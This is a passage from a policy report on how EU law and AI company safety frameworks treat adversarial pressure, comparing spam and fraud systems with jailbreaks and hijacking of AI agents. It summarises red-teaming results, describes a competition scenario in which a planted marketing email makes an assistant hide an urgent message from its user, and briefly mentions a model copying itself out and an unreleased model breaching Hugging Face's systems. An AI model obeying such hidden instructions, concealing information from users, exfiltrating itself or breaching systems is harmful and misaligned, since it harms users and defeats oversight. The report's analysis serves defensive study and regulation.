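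South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, uses a similar method. It defines "high-impact" AI as systems that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas, including energy, drinking water, healthcare, hiring and loan screening. Operators of these systems must manage risks, explain results and provide human oversight. As in Europe, the list includes loan screening but not spam filtering, and how hard people try to defeat a system doesn't affect whether it meets the definition.

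### Whether other laws cover attacks

A defender of Annex III can answer that its purpose is to protect people's health, safety and rights, not to list systems under attack, and that the EU has other laws on cybersecurity and fraud. Putting every heavily attacked system on the list would burden the makers of spam filters with duties such as rights assessments and human oversight, which were designed for decisions about people's lives.

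The Act allows for this argument. The last criterion in Article 7, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is how far existing EU law already provides redress and effective measures against the risk. The European Commission also notes that other EU legislation regulates the detection of money laundering. If the argument is right, those laws should contain duties that make up for the absence of Article 15(5).

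EU law already accounts for adversarial pressure in part, for content moderation on the largest platforms. The Digital Services Act requires these platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and Article 34 expressly includes intentional manipulation, for example through fake accounts. The AI Act makes these assessments and audits the starting point for examining AI systems embedded in such platforms. The largest platforms therefore have to consider people who game their systems, whether or not their classifiers count as high-risk, but smaller platforms do not have this duty.

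The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks since January 2025, requires them to test the computer systems behind their important functions. The authorities also select some institutions for a more demanding exercise, at least every three years, in which testers imitate the methods of real attackers. This exercise is adaptive, but it tests whether someone could break into or disrupt the bank. A criminal who buys phones with stolen card numbers doesn't need to break into anything, so a bank could do well in the exercise while its fraud model missed a new kind of fraudulent purchase.

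Payment law comes closer to addressing adversarial pressure. Under the technical standards for the EU's second Payment Services Directive, payment providers must monitor transactions for fraud and take known fraud scenarios into account. They can skip strong customer authentication for online payments that their analysis rates as low-risk, but only while their fraud rate stays below a set limit. For online card payments, the limit is 0.13% of total value to exempt payments up to €100, 0.06% for those up to €250 and 0.01% for those up to €500. A provider with €100 million of online card payments in a quarter could therefore have at most €130,000 of fraud to exempt payments up to €100, and at most €10,000 to exempt those up to €500.

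A provider that exceeds a limit for two quarters in a row loses the corresponding exemption until its rate recovers. Auditors must also check the method, the model and the reported rates at least once a year. These rules depend on the result rather than on how many criminals are trying or how skilled they are, so they become stricter when criminals start to succeed, whatever new method they have found. For a bank's card fraud model, the rules are arguably more suitable than Article 15(5) would be, because a provider can't satisfy them with a single test before launch.

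The payment rules still have gaps. The fraud rate counts only successful fraud, so it can stay flat while attempts rise, as card losses did in Britain. Stronger authentication does little against scams in which the real customer approves the payment. The rules also don't cover the system that checks loan applications for forged documents, because a loan application isn't a payment.

The spam filter is harder to find in these laws. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices that connect to a network, and most of its duties are due to apply from December 2027. A company that sells a filter for other firms' mail servers would have to assess its cybersecurity risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates. A filter that runs purely as an online service would mostly fall outside. The NIS2 Directive, which covers organisations in important sectors,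 reaches many email providers and obliges them to protect their networks and report serious incidents. (For banks, DORA largely takes its place.)

Both laws are about keeping attackers out of a system. Someone who adds 20 innocent words to an advertisement hasn't entered the filter, altered its code or interrupted the service. Neither law clearly settles whether the filter's response to those words counts as an exploitable vulnerability. They also don't set a level of spam that a filter must catch, or require its maker to test it against a spammer who adapts.

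The defence of the list is therefore fairly strong for card payments and the largest platforms, but weak for spam filters. That doesn't prove that spam filters need a new legal duty. Google rebuilt part of Gmail's filter to withstand manipulation although the AI Act didn't require it, and if a large provider's filter failed, its users would soon complain. A small company that sells a filter and rarely updates it has less reason to keep up with spammers, and its customers may not be able to tell that the filter is out of date until spam gets through.

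## How general-purpose models perform under attack

A spam filter does one thing, so it makes sense to ask how hard people try to defeat it. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks, and companies build the same model into many products. One customer may use it to summarise their own meeting notes, which nobody is trying to tamper with. Another may let it read and act on email from strangers, so anyone who knows the address can attack it.

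Test results vary just as widely. In February 2026 Anthropic published attack results for its model Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt to hijack it succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. When the model had only a restricted set of coding tools, none of 200 attempts succeeded, according to the website SuperAlign. Knowing which model a product uses is therefore not enough to tell how exposed the product is.

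### Jailbreaks and hijacked agents

People attack language models in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse, such as a request for help with making a nerve agent. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will read while it works for a user, who is usually the victim.

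*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces hijacking to an old computer security problem, the lack of a firm boundary between a developer's instructions and outside material. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) generally receives both as a single input, so a sentence in a stranger's email can have the same effect as an order from the user.

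Any product open to the public can attract jailbreakers, but a product is exposed to hijacking only if outsiders' material reaches it. The damage from hijacking depends on what the product lets the model do. A note summariser that follows a hidden instruction writes a bad summary, while an assistant with access to a bank account could send money. The harm from a jailbreak depends more on what the model can explain or do, and much of it may fall on people who never used the product.

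### Known attacks and new ones

CAISI tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. It used AgentDojo, a set of four simulated settings (an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack). In each test, the agent came across a hidden instruction while doing a legitimate task. The strongest previously known attack succeeded 11% of the time.

CAISI and testers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, then developed new attacks for this model. They used some of the office tasks to develop the attacks and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the product. The model is long out of date, but this is still an unusually clean comparison of static and adaptive tests because only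 the attacks changed.

Much larger static tests now exist. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) from the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested whether leading models would help with attacks in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The table shows how many of the jailbreaks were "universal", meaning they worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area.

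| | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the expert's 500 |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5** | 63 | 385 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 18 | 231 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0 | 0 |

The expert's list was half as long, so the counts understate the expert's advantage. The share of attacks that were universal rose from 6.3% to 77% against Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert hadn't tailored the list to any one model, so the difference comes from general experience. An attacker who also adapted to the model's answers could presumably do better.

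The zeros are harder to interpret, because finding no working attacks in 1,000 random draws is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Timm and colleagues estimate that their building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of 100 million would be 300,000 working attacks. FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls the result "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

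The team left out adaptive attacks because running them on every request would have cost too much, although it notes they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Results from UK AISI suggest the omission matters. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI's experts found one that got prohibited content from the model for every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied.

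Similarly, the security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, and Timm and colleagues tested the released model, so their results don't contradict UK AISI's. UK AISI expected further testing to reveal similar attacks.

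### How long an expert needs

Besides counting successful attacks, UK AISI records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes to jailbreak the older system, because a publicly known attack still worked. The newer one took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

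UK AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then. Seven hours is little work for a well-funded group, though the institute expects a novice to need far longer. The work also has to be done only once, because anyone who obtains a copy of the attack can use it until the developer finds and blocks it.

The improvement was also uneven. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended areas. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI (2025) reports that breaking safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Developers have evidently put their best protection where the possible harm is gravest. That is sensible, but it means that a good result on biology is poor evidence of how the same model would handle, say, a request to help with fraud.

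More capable models are not reliably harder to break. When UK AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences. A classification based on capability would therefore miss much of what makes a model resistant to attack.

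### A competition with 464 attackers

UK AISI's timings come from a small number of specialists. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with a broader sample of attackers, held by the security company Gray Swan with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

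In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker controls the text of a single marketing message. To succeed, the attacker has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all scenarios, the attack also has to stay hidden, so the user sees nothing odd in the final answer.

Participants succeeded against every model. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, 4.8% of attacks on agents that used software tools succeeded, compared with 2.5% of attacks on coding agents.

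These rates don't estimate what happens in daily use. The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, more than a real attacker would usually know. But they got only one turn and couldn't build up to their goal over a longer exchange, which made the test easier for the models. Dziemian and colleagues also found that a few skilled people had an outsized influence on the results, so a competition with different entrants might have produced quite different numbers.

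The team then tried 2,679 successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attackers who work on beating the best-defended model can evidently reuse their attacks against many others. Anyone who tests a new model only with attacks that beat weak models is likely to overestimate its defenses.

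### One success in many attempts

A success rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker may need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If each attack attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If the developer cuts the chance per attempt to 0.1%, 100 attempts have only a 9.5% chance of producing a success, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance. An attacker who can automate ten times as many attempts can therefore cancel out a tenfold improvement in the defence.

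Real attempts are not independent, and the measured results are well below what the formula predicts.

| | Success per attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hijacking tasks** | 57% | 25 | almost 100% | 80% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer** | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5, competition scenarios** | 0.5% | about 324 per scenario | about 80% | 35% |

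The last row uses the average number of attempts per scenario. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios and broke 13 of the scenarios. The prediction is rough because they didn't spread their effort evenly.

The main reason for the shortfall is probably that some targets are much weaker than others. If attacks succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly broken the weak one and none of the others. The share of scenarios broken is then 10%, rather than the 63% expected if every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success.

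Attackers who learn from failed attempts become more likely to succeed on later ones. If an attacker starts with a 1% chance per attempt and raises it to 5% after 50 failures, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 95%. Something like this may have happened in the competition, where successes against several models started to come faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an approach that worked and reused it. A company can make later attempts harder by closing the attacker's account or blocking an attack it has seen.

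So neither the single-attempt rate nor the formula is reliable, and testers have to measure repeated attempts directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does this for jailbreaks with simulated attackers that adjust to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it withstands all *n* attempts. The card also reports Gray Swan's results for hijacking. Within 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded against GPT-6 Astra an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan took the attacks from a fixed collection gathered in its earlier competitions, so 15 attempts designed for GPT-6 Astra might well succeed more often.

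### Why progress is hard to measure

Whether defences are improving depends on what counts as a failure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the problems researchers studied before. They warn that another decade of work may produce little meaningful progress.

The older problems had clear rules. In image recognition, for instance, an attacker could change each pixel by a small fixed amount and succeeded if the classifier then gave the wrong label. Success was easy to judge, and researchers could use calculus to search for the strongest attack, yet they still haven't fully solved the problem after more than ten years. Rando and colleagues give spam filtering as another well-defined task, in which the attacker wants the filter to classify a spam message as safe.

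A jailbreak succeeds if the model produces something harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and the attacker can type anything. That makes it hard to say which attacks a defence should withstand, or even what counts as an attack. For example, someone who pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it has obtained dangerous text, but hasn't revealed much of a weakness.

Searching for the worst-case attack is also difficult, because text can't be adjusted in tiny steps as pixels can. Rando and colleagues report that people were still finding stronger attacks than automated methods did. A defence may therefore survive an automated search only because the search was poor.

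Evaluation is also difficult. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and the judge can be wrong or open to attack itself. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does will get a nearly perfect score, whatever else it lets through. A model that refuses everything will also look safe. Because companies update their models without announcing it, another team may be unable to repeat a test.

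Timm and colleagues checked their automated graders against human judgements of 600 answers. The graders agreed with people 89% of the time and rarely raised false alarms, but they missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. When WIRED asked Google DeepMind about the results for Gemini, Rohin Shah, who directs its work on AGI safety, replied that not all jailbreaks are equally severe. He has a point, though Google DeepMind has an interest in saying so because it makes Gemini. No common scale exists for judging how severe a jailbreak is.

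The argument is weaker for hijacking. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a hijacker's goal is often clear, since the agent either sends an email or doesn't. In most of the competition's scenarios, a program checked whether the harmful action had happened. Usually, a language model was needed only to judge whether the attack stayed hidden.

There is also much evidence that safeguards have improved. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that hijacking attempts were succeeding less often, though with a caveat about sophisticated attackers. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the attacks they had collected, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. In OpenAI's automated hijacking tests, the share of attacks resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so failures fell from about one in 27 to one in 476.

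OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gain may come from how the company chose the requests. According to the system card, OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreaks by attacking its earlier models, which puts those models at a disadvantage.

Newer models don't always resist attacks better. Timm and colleagues' expert found 10 universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better, and sometimes worse, in the other four areas. *FrontierBreach*, a hijacking benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including one from the Gemini 4 family.

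Rando and colleagues anticipated the reply that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true in the average case, but see little improvement in the worst case. Given the evidence since, that looks too pessimistic. The time an expert needs to succeed is a rough measure of the worst case, and it rose from minutes to hours for at least one kind of request. But a determined expert still got through every time, so the improvements have so far delayed these attacks without preventing them.

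### Compared with spam, fraud and moderation

General-purpose models are facing many of the same attacks as older systems. Attackers learn from a model's answers, as Lowd and Meek's simulated spammers learned from a test account. They can try many variations with little effort. If one model refuses, they can move to another, much as criminals moved from well-protected payments to less protected ones.

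OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, that could break nearly all of the company's models up to GPT-5.5. It then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, which made the model highly resistant to them. Lowd and Meek got a similar result when they retrained spam filters on disguised spam. In both cases, the defender had plenty of examples of the attack. UK AISI's experts used their own attacks and still got past GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards before its launch.

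Open-ended tasks make the defender's job harder. A spam filter only delivers or blocks messages, but an assistant can read, write, buy things and run programs, and each ability gives a hijacker another possible goal. CAISI found that success rates and potential harm both varied greatly between goals. An average counts sending a harmless email to a stranger and stealing the user's files as one success each, so CAISI recommends also reporting the results for each goal.

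Companies may also get worse feedback about hijacked agents than about payment fraud, which cardholders eventually report. The victim of a well-hidden hijacking may see only a normal-looking summary, so a company could have a serious problem and receive hardly any complaints. In principle the agent's log shows what happened, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to check effectively.

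The most important difference may be how far a single weakness can spread. In the competition, one family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks may exploit weaknesses the models share in how they follow instructions. Unlike a flaw in one bank's fraud model, which mostly hurts that bank, a flaw in a popular language model can affect every product built on it, including products whose makers didn't expect anyone to attack them.

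Sharing can also help the defender, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can protect all its customers with one fix. That isn't possible for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. UK AISI points out that users can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring, and the developer cannot repair the copies already in use.

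## How rules for general-purpose models treat attackers

A general-purpose model has no set application domain, so the EU and the largest AI companies classify these models mainly by capability. Their rules cover attackers in far more detail than the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does. But most of that detail applies only to models that could cause severe harm, which leaves out many weaker models that strangers can attack.

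### Models with systemic risk

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, this is a risk that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread widely through the products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

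The number of operations used to train a model is commonly estimated as six per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. By this estimate, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10^23 operations, well below the threshold, while a model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text took about 3.6 × 10^25, well above it. The estimate does not depend on how many people want to attack the model.

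Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them adversarially, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page adds that providers should do this testing particularly before the model first goes on sale, and that outsiders may carry it out. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

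Adversarial testing under Article 55 is limited to finding and reducing systemic risks. That clearly includes a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, but probably not a hidden instruction that makes an assistant forward one customer's invoices, unless the same attack works on a great many products.

### The EU code of practice

Providers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a voluntary code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces. The experts assumed that the obligations it covers would apply to only about five to 15 companies.

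The chapter requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its examples of this pressure are jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks (further training to remove a model's refusals). The glossary doesn't define the phrase, and the chapter doesn't specify how robust is sufficient, but several other passages make the requirement more concrete.

When providers test a model's capabilities, they must use at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it. When they assess their safeguards, they must consider how far people have already bypassed them and how likely the safeguards are to become less effective. The chapter also lists possible sources of systemic risk, including the "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors", which is very close to what this report means by adversarial pressure.

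These duties continue after launch. A provider must normally send the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also update the report whenever it has reason to believe that its case for calling the risk acceptable no longer holds. Experts have found new jailbreaks within hours, so how well this second requirement works depends largely on how readily providers accept that a new jailbreak has undermined their case.

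The chapter treats model theft separately. Each provider must set a security goal that names the attackers its defences are meant to stop, much like a target level in IEC 62443. The goal must cover at least insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state. The glossary describes such a group as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, and who already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies and even the AI model, which might try to copy itself out.

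A model is exempt from the chapter's security measures if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free, but it makes less sense for sabotage. Someone who tampers with a model's training data may want to harm the companies that use that model, and downloading a different one wouldn't help them do that. Article 55's general duty of cybersecurity would still apply, but without the code's list of specific measures.

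The chapter doesn't mention agent hijacking. It covers models, not the products built on them, although providers should consider the surrounding software as far as they can reasonably foresee it. The four risks every provider must assess are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, help with large cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control. A hijacked assistant that empties one person's bank account doesn't clearly fall under any of them.

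### RAND's security levels

Many AI companies describe their protection against theft using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set it out in a 2024 report on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can remove the safeguards, as with an open-weight model. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, says in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, that the researchers identified 38 methods of attack. They estimated which kinds of attacker could use each method, then defined five levels of security.

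| Security level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| **1** | Amateurs |
| **2** | Professionals looking for easy opportunities |
| **3** | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| **4** | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| **5** | Top-priority operations by those agencies |

The EU code's team of ten professionals probably belongs at level 3. The scale helps a company work out what it would need to stop a given kind of attacker, but the company still has to decide which kind to prepare for. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which applies the same approach to research secrets, calls its framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now offers a first version of detailed requirements for data centres at the top level.

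Protecting a model's weights doesn't prevent jailbreaks. A company could keep the weights safe from every intelligence agency and still sell access to a model that any customer could jailbreak to get help with a cyberattack.

### What triggers a company's safeguards

Google's, Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks each start with a model's capabilities. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April, calls its thresholds for severe harm "critical capability levels". For example, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. This definition covers how much the model would help attackers but omits how hard they would work to get that help.

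Under the framework, Google deems a model's risk acceptable if the model reaches none of the critical levels and none of the lower "tracked" levels. If it reaches a level for misuse, Google considers attackers before releasing it to outsiders. Staff may look at how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, how widely the company plans to release the model, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. Few other rules tie a duty to adversarial pressure as directly as Google's, which call for stronger safeguards when attempts are frequent and allow weaker ones when they are rare.

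Google may also accept more risk if another company already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. Attackers would presumably use the less protected model anyway. But if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Google acknowledges that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless the whole industry adopts them.

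For models that reach a critical level for misuse, Google recommends protecting the weights at "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. For weapons, it reasons that the people a stolen model would help most are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it. For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but it recommends the same level because it expects defenders to adapt and thinks stricter security would hold back innovation too much. So Google considers who might attack, but it doesn't always match the security level to the strongest likely attacker.

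Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its present version in July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. Its recommendations for the industry name stronger attackers as models become more capable:

- If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, the safeguards should hold against individuals and fairly small teams.
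- If it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds, they should hold against well-funded and well-staffed groups, with the weights protected to about RAND's level 4.
- If it could automate the work of top research teams, they should also hold against users backed by leading states and against malicious insiders, including the company's own chief executive.

Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally. For the known kinds of weapon, it commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections. It expects them to meet the recommended standard but won't guarantee it, because of "continually adaptive attackers".

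Anthropic also distinguishes between routes of attack. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to give large numbers of people access to an unguarded model, which was its main worry about weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company finished in October 2026. It wanted the system to match the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks, and eventually to stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers.

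OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical model could open new ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, a model with High capability in biology or chemistry always needs security controls, but needs safeguards against misuse only if OpenAI releases it to outsiders.

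In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices meet the EU code and a Californian law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had breached the AI company Hugging Face's systems, and another, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

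Checking capability first makes sense for jailbreaks. If a model has no useful information about nerve agents, no number of jailbreaks can extract any, and elaborate safeguards would waste money. But checking capability first works badly for hijacking, because a hijacked model can forward a file or approve a refund without specialized knowledge.

### Microsoft's grades for AI flaws

Microsoft's severity scale suits hijacking better because it doesn't depend on the model's general capability. Microsoft grades security flaws reported in its AI products largely by what an attacker could gain and how much the victim would have to do. If hidden instructions let an attacker steal another user's data or perform privileged actions in that user's name, the flaw is "Critical" when the victim doesn't have to do anything and "Important" when the victim has to click at least once. Staff also consider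 how easy the flaw is to exploit.

Suppose an attacker emails 10,000 people whose assistants share the same flaw. If the attack works as soon as the assistant reads the message, it could reach all 10,000 accounts. If each person must first click a link and 2% do, it reaches 200. Each victim loses the same amount in both cases, so the different grades for these two attacks reflect how easily the attack succeeds rather than how badly it hurts each victim.

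Microsoft grades classifier evasion on the same scale. But a spammer who gets an advertisement past a filter hasn't stolen data or acted in anyone's name, so the flaw wouldn't fit either grade's description. Jailbreaks that only produce harmful text get no severity grade. Microsoft decides whether to investigate them partly by how detailed the answer is and whether the information was already available.

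These grades help Microsoft decide how urgently to deal with a reported flaw. They don't record how many people are looking for such flaws, and they don't bind other companies.

### A weak model that strangers can reach

Suppose a small software company sells hotels an assistant that reads guests' emails, looks up their bookings and can refund up to €200 at a time. The assistant runs on a free, open-source model with 8 billion parameters, the size described earlier. Anyone who knows a hotel's email address can send the assistant instructions.

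The Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is 10^23 operations, according to Mayer Brown. This model exceeds that threshold, but its training would have needed about 14 times the computing it used to reach the threshold for systemic risk. The table shows which rules would apply.

| Rule | Does it apply? |
|---|---|
| **High-risk requirements, including Article 15** | No, because hotel bookings and refunds are not a listed use |
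| **Article 55** | No, unless the Commission decides that the model poses a systemic risk |
| **Duty to inform companies that build on the model** | No, because the model is free and open-source |
| **Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI** | Yes |
| **The developer's own safety framework** | Only if it has one, and the model would probably be below every threshold |
| **Microsoft's grades** | No, because the assistant isn't a Microsoft product |

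The duty to inform is the most promising of these. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists it among the duties that apply to every general-purpose model except free, open-source ones. If the software company used a commercial model instead, the provider would have to give the company documentation that should help it understand what the model can and can't do. If the company learned how easily strangers could hijack the model, it might choose another one or have a person approve each refund.

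But Article 53, which contains this duty, doesn't require adversarial testing, and a provider that has never tested its model against hijacking has no results to pass on. Even a provider that tests thoroughly couldn't know how vulnerable the finished assistant would be to hijacking.

The only duty that clearly applies may help attackers a little. Mayer Brown reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, an AI agent that deals with people must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Guests have good reason to want this disclosure, but an attacker can also learn from it that hidden instructions are worth trying.

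Other laws cover part of the gap. EU data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data appropriately secure, and that would include the guests' bookings. The Cyber Resilience Act would help mainly if the company sold the assistant as software rather than running it purely as an online service.

This seems to be enough for refunds at a single hotel. The €200 limit caps each loss, the hotel that bears the loss can switch refunds off, and compulsory adversarial tests would burden small companies most. The argument is less convincing for bookings, because guests whose travel dates and home addresses leak never chose the assistant. One successful attack could also work at every hotel that uses the assistant. If 5,000 hotels used it and each paid ten false €200 refunds before anyone noticed, they would lose €10 million in total.

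More models may fall into this gap. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter want the rules to cover only the most advanced models. They have urged the Commission to reconsider the 10^25 threshold because hundreds of models could pass it within a few years. Narrowing the rules this way would spare many providers duties meant for catastrophic risks, but it would also end their duty under Article 55 to test their models adversarially, even if thousands of companies had connected those models to their email.

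## How adversarial pressure could be rated, with six systems compared

To cover products like the hotel assistant without burdening every company that builds on a weak model, a regulator would need to know which products people are likely to attack. Engineers already grade how difficult an attack is, and researchers have proposed ways to describe potential attackers. These methods don't measure adversarial pressure directly, but they help a regulator decide what to ask. Two people rating the same system would also need to usually agree on the answers.

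### Grading the difficulty of an attack

The Common Criteria, the source of the points method in the headlamp example, score attacks on the same five factors. For time, an attack that takes no more than a day scores 0, and one that takes over six months scores 19. The total gives the "attack potential" someone needs to succeed, which is basic up to 9 points, enhanced-basic up to 13, moderate up to 19, high up to 24, and beyond high from 25.

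The table applies the method to two attacks on AI systems, using rough judgements. In the first, a spammer with no access to the filter adds innocent words to an email, as in Lowd and Meek's study. In the second, someone breaks into a hospital's network and alters a mammogram before the AI reads it.

| | Adding innocent words to spam | Altering a mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Up to a day: 0 | Up to a month: 4 |
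| **Expertise** | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| **Knowledge of the system** | Public: 0 | Restricted: 3 |
| **Opportunity** | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| **Equipment** | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| **Total** | 3 (basic) | 23 (high) |

Like the FDA's exploitability ratings, the points don't measure how many people want to attack a system. Fooling an app that identifies garden birds might also score 3, though hardly anyone has a reason to try.

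Smart card evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it. The same split would suit language models, since anyone with a copy can quickly reuse a jailbreak that took experts hours to find.

### Describing the attacker

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) grades attackers instead of attacks. The taxonomy is mainly for developers of open-weight models. It rates attackers on six attributes, each with four or five tiers: skill with AI, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and Zhang based them on what past attackers spent. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000.

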